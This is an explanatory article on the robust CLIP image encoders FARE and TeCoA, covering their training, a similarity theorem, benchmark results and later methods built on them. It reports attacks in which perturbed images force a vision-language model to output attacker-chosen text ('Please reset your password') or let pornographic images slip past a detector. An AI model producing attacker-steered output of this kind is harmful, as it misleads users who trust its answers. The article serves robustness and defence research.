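# How Researchers Have Used and Tested Christian Schlarmann's Robust CLIP Models

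## The released CLIP models and how they were trained

Robust CLIP is a set of four image encoders that keep part of their accuracy when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to a picture. Christian Schlarmann, Naman Deep Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, three of them at the University of Tübingen, released the encoders in February 2024 and described them in *Robust CLIP* (2024). All four are modified copies of the image encoder in CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that many other systems use to process images. The group trained two of them with FARE, a method it devised, and two with an older method, TeCoA.

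### CLIP and the models that read images through it

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and pieces of text into vectors (lists of numbers), called embeddings, in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch, training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered the similarity between mismatched pairs. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

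CLIP can then sort pictures into classes without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP embeds the prompts and the picture. The predicted class is the one whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training images, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on those labels.

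A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, and LLaVA is a widely used open example. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues multiplied the features that CLIP's encoder produces for each image patch by a trainable matrix, which gives them the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the results alongside the words of the question. Training first updated only the matrix, then the matrix and the language model together. The CLIP encoder's weights did not change in either stage. LLaVA-1.5, the version that Schlarmann and colleagues tested, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and uses CLIP's 336-pixel encoder, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

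*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) connects the same parts differently. It passes the frozen encoder's patch features through a trainable module, the resampler, and adds cross-attention layers to a frozen language model so that the language model can use those features to predict the next word. All five OpenFlamingo models use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, a large transformer that cuts the image into squares 14 pixels wide.

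In both designs, all the components after the encoder were trained to use the vectors of one particular CLIP model. Users who switched to an encoder with very different vectors would have to retrain those components. Schlarmann and colleagues wanted to avoid this retraining, which explains most of the differences between FARE and TeCoA.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed to make a model get it wrong. For images, the change is usually limited by the perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to 4. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute which direction of change does the most harm for each pixel, then change the image in that direction in many small steps.

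Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo by making small changes to its input images. At 1/255, a change that is hardly visible, the CIDEr score of its captions for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, fell from 84.0 to 9.6. CIDEr counts the word sequences that a caption shares with human captions, gives rare ones more weight, and can exceed 100. When they shuffled human captions at random among the images, the average score was about 3. At 4/255, they made the model write "Please reset your password" for every image they attacked. Such attacks put honest users at risk, because they may ask an assistant about a picture that a stranger has doctored and then trust the answer.

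### The two training losses

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model throughout its training and correct its errors on the attacked inputs. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied the idea to a finished CLIP model, a procedure known as adversarial fine-tuning. They reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Their loss, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), treats CLIP as an ordinary classifier. Write φ for the image encoder in training, ψ for the text encoder, *x* for an image with the correct class *y*, *z* for a perturbed version of it, and *t*ₖ for the prompt of class *k*. The loss is the cross-entropy over the *K* class prompts, 1,000 in the case of ImageNet:

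$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y,z) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

It is small when the perturbed image lies much closer to the correct prompt than to the others.

Each TeCoA update uses a batch of labelled images. For each image, the training program computes the cosine similarity to every class prompt and the resulting loss, then calculates how changing each pixel would affect that loss. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and reduces any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats these steps several times to produce an adversarial example for the current encoder. The program then keeps the perturbed image fixed and adjusts the image encoder's weights to lower the loss on it. The text encoder and the prompts do not change during training.

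Schlarmann and colleagues had two objections to TeCoA. Its loss contains only the class texts of ImageNet, so it does not constrain an image's similarity to any other text, and accuracy on classes outside ImageNet can drop sharply. The loss also depends only on cosines, which do not change with an embedding's length. Training can therefore stretch or shrink the embeddings, but vision-language models use the vectors at their actual length. The group wrote that retraining the connection between encoder and language model could fix the length problem, but they saw no easy fix for the narrow set of texts.

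FARE, short for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings, drops the texts and the labels altogether. With φ_Org for the original, frozen CLIP encoder, its loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{z}\ \lVert \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) - \phi(z) \rVert^2, \quad \text{where no pixel value of } z \text{ is more than } \varepsilon \text{ away from that of } x,$$

or, in words, the largest squared distance that an attacker within the budget can open up between the new encoder's embedding of the perturbed image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one.

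In each update, the frozen encoder first embeds the clean image to set a target. The program then changes the pixels step by step, as in TeCoA, except that each step increases the distance between the new encoder's embedding and this target. Finally, it adjusts the new encoder's weights to bring the perturbed image's embedding back towards the target. The unmodified image is one of the permitted choices of *z*, so a low loss also means that clean images have kept roughly their old embeddings. Users need this to swap one encoder for the other without retraining. The squared distance does not seem essential, since average accuracy hardly changed when the group replaced it with the sum of absolute differences on a smaller encoder.

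Measurements support the general complaint about drift. On 500 clean ImageNet images, the mean squared distance from the original embedding was 292.7 for the stronger TeCoA model and 47.6 for its FARE counterpart. Under attack at 4/255, the distances were 335.0 for TeCoA, 81.9 for FARE and 903.8 for the original CLIP. These distances combine changes in length and direction, so they don't show which of the two objections matters more.

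In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, an independent group, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), examined the narrowness of the texts. They generated adversarial examples from 10,000 ImageNet images with the attacks used in TeCoA and FARE training. Before any attack, the images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with their class prompt and 0.313 with a detailed caption. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, and FARE's to 0.170 and 0.157. TeCoA's attack thus mainly reduces the match with the label, while FARE's removes more of the other content. Waseda and colleagues still consider FARE incomplete, because real attacks on CLIP often target a text and FARE's training attack uses none. Their own method combines FARE's distance with captions. Researchers were still building on both losses in October 2026, when *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness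 of Vision-Language Models* (2026) presented another way to limit drift from the original CLIP.

### What the similarity theorem guarantees

FARE's loss never mentions text, so it is fair to ask why zero-shot classification should survive it. Schlarmann and colleagues answered with a theorem. For any image *x* and text *t*, with φ_FT for the fine-tuned encoder,

$$|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

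The cosine of two vectors is their inner product after both are scaled to length 1. The text vector is the same before and after fine-tuning, so the cosine can change by no more than the distance between the two scaled image vectors. That distance comes partly from the shift itself and partly from the difference in length between the two embeddings. By the triangle inequality, the difference in length cannot exceed the shift, which gives the bound its factor of two. The same algebra holds when the new encoder embeds a perturbed image and the old one embeds the clean image, so a small FARE loss also limits how far an attacker can move the cosines.

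Suppose the old and new embeddings of a photograph both have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart. Under the bound, each cosine can then move by at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the photograph's cosine was 0.30 with "A photo of a cat" and 0.15 with "A photo of a dog", the first could fall to 0.20 and the second rise to 0.25, which would change the label from cat to dog. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a swap between any two classes whose cosines are less than 0.2 apart. (When the lengths are exactly equal, the part of the proof that concerns length drops out and the true limit is 0.05, but classes less than 0.1 apart could still swap.) The theorem limits how far the cosines can move but does not guarantee accuracy, since a lead of 0.2 is large for a model in which an image and its correct prompt have an average cosine below 0.3.

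The real shifts are also much larger than the one in the example. A mean squared distance of 47.6 corresponds to a typical shift of about 6.9. At that distance, the theorem guarantees that cosines change by at most 0.1 only if the embeddings are about 138 units long. If their length is 10, the bound is 1.38, which excludes almost nothing.

The theorem applies even less directly to LLaVA. It concerns CLIP's final embedding, which the encoder computes from a single summary position, the class token, while LLaVA uses the outputs at all positions from one layer earlier. The group computed FARE's loss on the class token only, because this gave good results in early experiments and using all tokens took more memory and computation without improving anything. Experiments showed that the other outputs also stay usable. The theorem explains why the loss is sensible, but the evidence for the encoders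 has to come from tests.

### The four encoders

The release consists of FARE-2, FARE-4, TeCoA-2 and TeCoA-4, where the number is the maximum perturbation used in training, in units of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues offered two levels because training against larger perturbations makes an encoder harder to attack but usually less accurate on ordinary images. All four are versions of ViT-L/14, the size that OpenFlamingo uses. Each file is about 1.1 gigabytes and holds only the image encoder, which users pair with CLIP's original text encoder for classification. The code is also public, and the FARE-2 model card puts that encoder under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

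The group trained every encoder for two epochs (passes over the training images) on ImageNet, at a resolution of 224 pixels. With 128 images per update, this comes to about 20,000 updates, each preceded by 10 attack steps of size 1/255. FARE needs no labels, so it could have used any collection of images, but the group used ImageNet to allow comparison with TeCoA. They estimated that training took about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training. This is plausible because two epochs amount to some 2.6 million image views, against 12.8 billion in CLIP's 32 passes over 400 million pairs, and the attack steps multiply the work per view roughly elevenfold.

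The Tübingen group retrained TeCoA for the release because Mao and colleagues, who developed the method, had no ViT-L/14 model that would fit LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. Mao and colleagues had trained a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, for 10 epochs with two attack steps per update and perturbations of up to 1/255. The Tübingen group used its own settings, which it had chosen in trials with FARE's loss. In those trials it preferred a lower learning rate, which improved accuracy on other datasets but reduced robustness on ImageNet. These choices could have put TeCoA at a disadvantage.

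To check, the group trained a ViT-B/32 encoder with TeCoA at 1/255 and compared it with the original TeCoA encoder. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 54.6% to 70.3%, and accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. Across the other datasets, clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.1% and robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%. The new settings evidently did not harm TeCoA at that encoder size and attack strength. The comparison cannot show whether a separate search for the large encoder's settings would have improved TeCoA further. Results for "TeCoA-2" or "TeCoA-4" in later work refer to the Tübingen versions.

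### The scores in 2024

The 2024 paper's main test used each encoder in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, with nothing else changed. The scores below are averages over two captioning datasets (COCO and Flickr30k) and two question-answering datasets (VQAv2 and TextVQA). Later researchers have used these scores as a baseline for the models.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
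|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The averages mix CIDEr scores with percentages of correct answers, so they are useful for ranking the encoders but are not percentages themselves. The clean column covers all available samples, and the attack columns cover 500 images per dataset.

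With the original encoder, LLaVA is useless under attack at either budget. With FARE-4, it scores 26.3 points at 4/255, about a third of the original encoder's score on clean images, so FARE-4 is robust only relative to the original. FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by 9.8 points on clean images but by only 2.3 at 4/255. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is therefore mostly on clean images, as one would expect from a loss that keeps the embeddings close to the original ones. OpenFlamingo shows a similar pattern with smaller margins. FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by 5.6 points on clean images and by 0.6 at 4/255, while FARE-2 is 1.4 points behind TeCoA-2 at 4/255.

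## Replacing CLIP without retraining: how other researchers use and modify the models

An encoder is compatible with CLIP if it can replace CLIP in a larger system without changes to the other components. Its vectors must have the same format as CLIP's and similar values. Any fine-tuned copy of CLIP's image encoder keeps the format, but even FARE preserves the values only roughly. LLaVA still worked with FARE-4 but lost 11.2 points on clean images. Each released model can replace only the encoder it was fine-tuned from, so a system built on another encoder needs its own robust version.

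Other researchers use the released weights unchanged, train new encoders with the same recipe, or change the method itself. Readers should check which of these a later paper does, because a baseline labelled "FARE" is often a model that the researchers trained themselves, sometimes on different data.

### Image similarity and the detection of unsafe images

Members of the original group used the released weights to measure how alike two pictures look. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the cosine similarity of the two image embeddings and tests this measure on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements. Each item in NIGHTS has a reference image and two alternatives, which differ in, for example, pose, colour or the number of objects. People chose the alternative that looked more like the reference. The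 score is the share of items on which that alternative also has the higher cosine similarity to the reference, and guessing would give 50%.

The original CLIP matched human judgments on 81.7% of the items, FARE-4 on 87.2% and TeCoA-4 on 89.1%. Robust training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it increased agreement with people. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses fine detail that carries little meaning, and cite earlier findings that robust models, like people, rely more on shape than on texture. They then attacked the reference image at 4/255 with APGD, a standard gradient-based attack that adjusts its step size automatically. Agreement fell to 0.0% for CLIP, 65.4% for FARE-4 and 74.9% for TeCoA-4.

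TeCoA therefore does better on both measures. One likely reason is that the task compares the new encoder's embeddings only with each other, so they don't need to stay compatible with the original ones.

The same group's test on unsafe images came out differently, although it too compares images only with images. Croce and colleagues built a detector from 1,500 labelled pictures: 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 in between as a buffer for doubtful cases. The detector gives each new picture the label of its closest match. The attacker knows the encoder but not the labelled collection, and alters a pornographic picture until its embedding moves towards those of 16 neutral ones. At a budget of 8/255, the detector's accuracy on pornographic pictures fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with plain CLIP, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with FARE. The group trained this FARE encoder for the study from a CLIP model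 with a different architecture, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, and it is not one of the four released models.

A TeCoA version of the same network scored 79.0% on clean pornographic pictures and 70.4% under attack. Croce and colleagues think that FARE preserves the original features over a wider range of images, which would be useful even where no other component depends on them. The choice between FARE and TeCoA is less clear for a moderator who checks the buffer by hand. Under attack, FARE passed 18.6% of the pornographic pictures as neutral and TeCoA only 8.2%, because TeCoA's detector put many of them in the buffer. But without an attack, TeCoA passed 9.8% of the pornographic pictures, against 1.2% for FARE, and labelled 16.8% of neutral pictures pornographic, against 7.2% for FARE.

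### LEAF: a robust text encoder to go with FARE

FARE protects only against altered images, but an attacker may also be able to alter text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), trains a copy of the text encoder so that its embedding of a slightly misspelt sentence stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the correct one. The misspelling is limited by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters inserted, deleted or replaced, and LEAF trains with a limit of one.

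Characters can't be shifted slightly in the most harmful direction, as pixels can, so the training program has to test different changes. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that shifts the embedding most. Then it tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that shifts the embedding most. Because every sentence gets the same number of trials, the program can process a batch of sentences at once. Attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds on average, against 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer, an earlier attack. The resulting encoder was almost as robust as one trained with Charmer.

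Changing a single character can turn one English word into another and so change the sentence's meaning. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such changes in training, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for FARE with the original text encoder. They therefore excluded changes that produce another English word.

The table gives their results for ViT-L/14, in per cent. The image encoder is FARE-2, attacked at 2/255. The AG-News task is to sort news articles by topic, and the attacker may change one character.

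| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| FARE | Original | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

The robust image encoder mainly protects against changes to the image, and the robust text encoder mainly protects against changes to the text. Using both lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 3.8 points. The two can be trained separately because each learns to match the original CLIP's embeddings, which are already aligned across images and text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that separate training leaves a gap, since they did not test attacks that alter the image and text together.

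Text encoders can be swapped in the same way. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, uses CLIP text encoders to process prompts, and the group put LEAF encoders into two versions without retraining anything else. When prompts were misspelt, images from the larger version, SDXL, matched the intended prompt better than they did with the original encoders. When searching COCO photographs by caption, the original ViT-L/14 model ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of captions, and for 30.7% after an attacker had changed two characters. The robust pair of encoders scored 48.7% and 40.2%. According to the model page by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, users can load the released models like any other CLIP model.

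### Changes to the training method

Researchers who propose a new method need TeCoA and FARE as baselines, and many have adopted the Tübingen group's settings for them. Waseda and colleagues used them for TeCoA and confirmed in their own runs that they consistently work better than TeCoA's original ones. This makes it less likely that the Tübingen group had put TeCoA at a disadvantage.

Their own method, QT-AFT, adds a second term to the distance that FARE minimizes. A vision-language model first describes every ImageNet picture in about 50 words, and the new term trains the encoder to match each attacked picture to its description. They tested this on ViT-B/16, a smaller encoder, and retrained the baselines for it. Under attack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. Using class labels instead of descriptions gave 23.3%,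 so most of the gain came from the more detailed text.

The gain disappeared on ViT-L/14, where Waseda and colleagues compared QT-AFT with the publicly released FARE weights. Over 12 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under attack and FARE 25.5%, although QT-AFT was 2.6 points better on clean images. FARE leads under attack only because of PCAM, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples. Without it, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gave the same answer would also score the same in both cases, so this result is not evidence of useful robustness.

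CARE, the method in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), trains two copies of the encoder side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. Extra loss terms keep the copies' outputs on clean images similar, and a running average of their weights becomes the final model. On ViT-L/14, trained and attacked at 4/255, CARE reached 34.5% over 13 datasets, compared with 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA. Training CARE took 83 hours on four large graphics processors, compared with 50 for FARE, and used about twice as much memory.

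Nguyen and colleagues started from the observation that TeCoA is stronger on ImageNet and FARE is stronger on other datasets. The evidence for ImageNet is strong, with TeCoA-4 scoring 44.3% and FARE-4 33.3% under the same attack. On other datasets, FARE has a clear advantage only on clean images, where it leads by about 7 points at both training strengths. Under attack, FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by only half a point, and FARE-2 trails TeCoA-2 by 6.5 points at 4/255, a stronger attack than either model was trained against.

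Nguyen and colleagues do not state where their ViT-L/14 baselines came from, but the scores are probably the published ones. Their LLaVA scores for CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, averaged over the four datasets, match the 2024 averages in every column, and a new attack on 500 randomly chosen images would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly. In LLaVA, CARE averages 64.6 on clean images, 38.6 at 2/255 and 27.4 at 4/255. FARE-4 scores 0.4 points higher on clean images, while CARE scores 2.3 points higher at 2/255 and 1.1 points higher at 4/255.

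CARE's improvement over FARE on unfamiliar datasets looks real, since it was the same 2.1 points on ViT-B/32, where Nguyen and colleagues retrained all the methods themselves. Its lead over TeCoA on ImageNet is more doubtful. Under attack, CARE was 2.8 points ahead on ViT-L/14 but 3.2 points behind on ViT-B/32. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues used a rate five times as high as Waseda and colleagues did, and the Tübingen group had found that a lower rate reduces robustness on ImageNet.

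In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present DAFT, which combines FARE's distance with captions, as QT-AFT does, but uses human captions from COCO. An extra term requires an attacked picture to lie closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They trained ViT-L/14 at 4/255 and retrained all the baselines on COCO, so their "FARE" is not the released model. Over 11 datasets at 4/255, DAFT scored 23.0% and FARE 21.6%. In LLaVA at the same budget, DAFT gained 2.1 CIDEr points on captions and 0.9 points on questions, but it scored slightly lower on clean images in all three tests.

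Most of DAFT's robustness comes from FARE's part of the loss. At 2/255, the average caption score was 30.1 after training with the captions alone, 39.2 with FARE's distance alone, and 41.5 with both. Wang and colleagues did not include QT-AFT among their baselines, so it is unclear whether their way of using captions works better than QT-AFT's.

R-Adapt departs furthest from the original approach because it leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first looked for the parts of FARE that make it robust. They progressively replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder with those of a FARE encoder, starting from the input, and attacked each hybrid at 4/255. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, FARE's first layer alone raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Adding the next part, the first attention module, raised it to 80.7%,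 and the remaining layers added little. In the FARE encoder, this module produced almost the same output for 500 random pictures as for a blank white one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

R-Adapt imitates both effects. A filter slightly blurs the picture before it enters the encoder, and a fixed array of numbers wholly or mostly replaces the output of the first attention module. Researchers can get the array by feeding a white picture to either ordinary CLIP or a FARE model. For the best version, R-Adapt⁺, Nie and colleagues optimised the array on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures. Across 16 datasets, R-Adapt⁺ averaged 67.0% on clean images and 57.2% on images attacked at 4/255, while FARE, which they retrained on ImageNet, averaged 56.2% and 52.8%.

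The attack was probably too weak to establish these results. FARE lost only 3.4 points in this test, far less than in any of the others. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the FARE model of Nie and colleagues fell from 57.1% to 55.5% at 4/255, while the released FARE-4 fell from 53.1% to 15.2% when Waseda and colleagues attacked it at the same budget. Another warning sign is that PGD, a simpler attack than APGD, did more damage to R-Adapt⁺. Under PGD, R-Adapt⁺ scored 53.5% and FARE scored 53.7%, so R-Adapt⁺ no longer had an advantage.

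The next table shows the four comparisons with FARE. All scores are average accuracies in per cent, and all the FARE models were trained at 4/255.

| New method | FARE baseline | Datasets | FARE, clean | New method, clean | FARE at 4/255 | New method at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT | Released weights | 12 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| CARE | Probably published scores | 13 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 32.4 | 34.5 |
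| DAFT | Retrained on COCO | 11 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 |
| R-Adapt⁺ | Retrained on ImageNet | 16 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |

FARE's own score under attack ranges from 21.6% to 52.8%, a spread many times larger than any new method's gain over FARE. The last column therefore isn't a fair way to rank the new methods. It would put DAFT last, even though DAFT beat the FARE model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data.

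Part of the spread comes from the choice of datasets and part from the training data. On STL-10, a collection of animals and vehicles, FARE scored 74.3% under attack in the tests by Waseda and colleagues and 74.4% in those by Nguyen and colleagues, but the version trained on COCO scored 55.9%. The unmodified CLIP encoder isn't a fixed baseline either, since its captions for clean COCO images in LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 in the CARE paper and 121.6 in the DAFT paper.

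### Newer encoders and vision-language models

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues expected FARE to work on encoders other than the one they had released. This was reasonable because FARE needs only an image encoder and a set of pictures, and it has so far proved correct for encoders. Croce and colleagues applied FARE to three further CLIP models and to DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. TeCoA cannot train the DINO models because they have no text encoder to embed the class names. With FARE, DINO's agreement with people on NIGHTS rose slightly, from 90.2% to 90.9%, and its score under attack at 4/255 rose from 1.1% to 72.2%.

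The method also works on larger models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained FARE versions of ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, two CLIP models from the open-source project OpenCLIP. With the original text encoders, the H model scored 76.8% on clean ImageNet images, only 0.4 points less than before FARE training, and 48.4% on images attacked at 2/255. The g model did worse, at 73.8% and 41.8%, which the group thinks may be due to a smaller training batch. They did not have enough computing power to train the largest image encoders.

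There is much less evidence from newer vision-language models. Waseda, Nguyen, Wang and their colleagues all tested their encoders in LLaVA, and Waseda and colleagues also used OpenFlamingo. Both systems use CLIP. Wang and colleagues expect their method to help models with other encoders but left the test to future work. Nie and colleagues applied R-Adapt to the more recent Qwen3-VL, but R-Adapt does not retrain the encoder. Testing whether FARE itself transfers would require training a robust copy of a newer model's own encoder and substituting it for the original without changing the rest of the model.

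## The loss of accuracy on unmodified images

Attackers have not modified most of the images that a model processes, and on these the robust encoders usually do worse than the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the loss on 13 classification datasets that they had not used for fine-tuning. CLIP's accuracy averaged 73.1%, compared with 67.0% for FARE-2, 61.1% for FARE-4, 60.0% for TeCoA-2 and 54.2% for TeCoA-4. Exceptions include the image-similarity task, on which robust encoders agree with people more often than CLIP does. Some later fine-tuning methods reportedly lose less accuracy.

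### Where the losses fall

The table shows clean accuracy in per cent on seven of the 13 datasets, and on ImageNet, which the average leaves out.

| Dataset | CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 | TeCoA-2 | TeCoA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
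| Cars (makes and models) | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

FARE loses little or no accuracy on clear photographs of common things. It loses more on datasets whose classes differ in small details, such as car models or flower species, and by far the most on EuroSAT. FARE-4 scores 18.3% on that dataset, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among its ten kinds of land use. Without EuroSAT, FARE-2's average accuracy is about 3 points below CLIP's instead of 6, while FARE-4's is still about 9 points below.

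FARE-4 lost 17.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 3.3 on STL-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. CIFAR-10's images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10's are 96, so the larger loss seems to come from the low resolution rather than the classes.

LLaVA's captions also worsen more with FARE-4 than with CLIP when pictures are blurred or foggy. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) degraded COCO photographs in 15 ordinary ways and measured how much caption scores fell between the mildest and most severe levels. In fog, the score fell by 14% with CLIP and 84% with FARE-4. With an out-of-focus blur, it fell by 27% with CLIP and 61% with FARE-4. JPEG compression was an exception, lowering the score by 11% with CLIP and 8% with FARE-4.

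On unmodified images, LLaVA's losses depend on the task. In the 2024 tests, FARE-4 lowered its score by 8% on the general questions of VQAv2, 11% on COCO captions, 21% on Flickr30k captions and 26% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in the image. The TextVQA loss was also 26% with LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter language model, which is nearly twice the size of the first one tested, so a larger language model evidently can't restore details that the encoder has dropped. On science questions that come with a written explanation, accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.3%, perhaps because the explanation supplies much of the necessary information.

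Schlarmann and colleagues also tested object hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the picture. They used the POPE benchmark, in which a model answers whether a named object appears in a COCO photograph. The objects are random, common, or often found alongside the things in the picture. POPE's F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model identifies. LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP, 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4, 75.9 with TeCoA-2 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67.

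The group interpreted the lower scores as more hallucination, but F1 also falls when a model overlooks objects that are present. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) reported both F1 and accuracy for LLaVA, using a FARE-4 encoder that they had retrained at a higher resolution. F1 was 77.1 with FARE-4 and 86.4 with CLIP, and accuracy was 80.2% and 87.1%. These figures imply that LLaVA overlooked about a third of the objects present with FARE-4 and just under a fifth with CLIP. It wrongly reported an absent object in roughly 6% of cases with FARE-4 and 7% with CLIP, so the robust encoder's lower F1 came from missed objects rather than more hallucination.

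In their conclusion, Schlarmann and colleagues wrote that most users will not give up ordinary performance for robustness, and that this makes their models a good choice for practical use. This is a good reason to choose FARE over TeCoA, which loses more ordinary performance at the same training strength, but a weaker reason to choose it over the original CLIP. A user with clear photographs of everyday objects may hardly notice the loss with FARE-2, but someone who needs LLaVA to read signs would lose a quarter of its score with FARE-4. If the group is right about most users, many would keep the original encoder.

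### Is narrow training data to blame?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspect that fine-tuning fits the encoders too closely to ImageNet. (They are not the group that developed DAFT.) As a remedy, they built ΔCLIP using adversarial pre-training, which includes attacked images in a model's main training on web-scale data. In each update, they altered a batch of images to match the wrong captions, then trained the image encoder to match the altered images to the right ones. The text encoder, trained beforehand on ordinary data, stayed fixed.

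The images came from DataComp-1B, a large collection of web images. To save computation, Wang and colleagues started with images 112 pixels wide, then moved to 224 and 336 pixels for the last, much shorter stages. The table gives their clean accuracies in per cent. OpenCLIP here is an ordinary encoder of FARE's size that other researchers trained on public web data.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Cars | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT |
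|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 75.5 | 70.8 | 77.9 | 95.6 | 62.6 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 76.6 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 94.9 | 61.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | 46.5 | 89.6 | 94.7 | 62.3 |
| FARE-4 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 63.8 | 76.3 | 18.2 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 46.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 37.8 |

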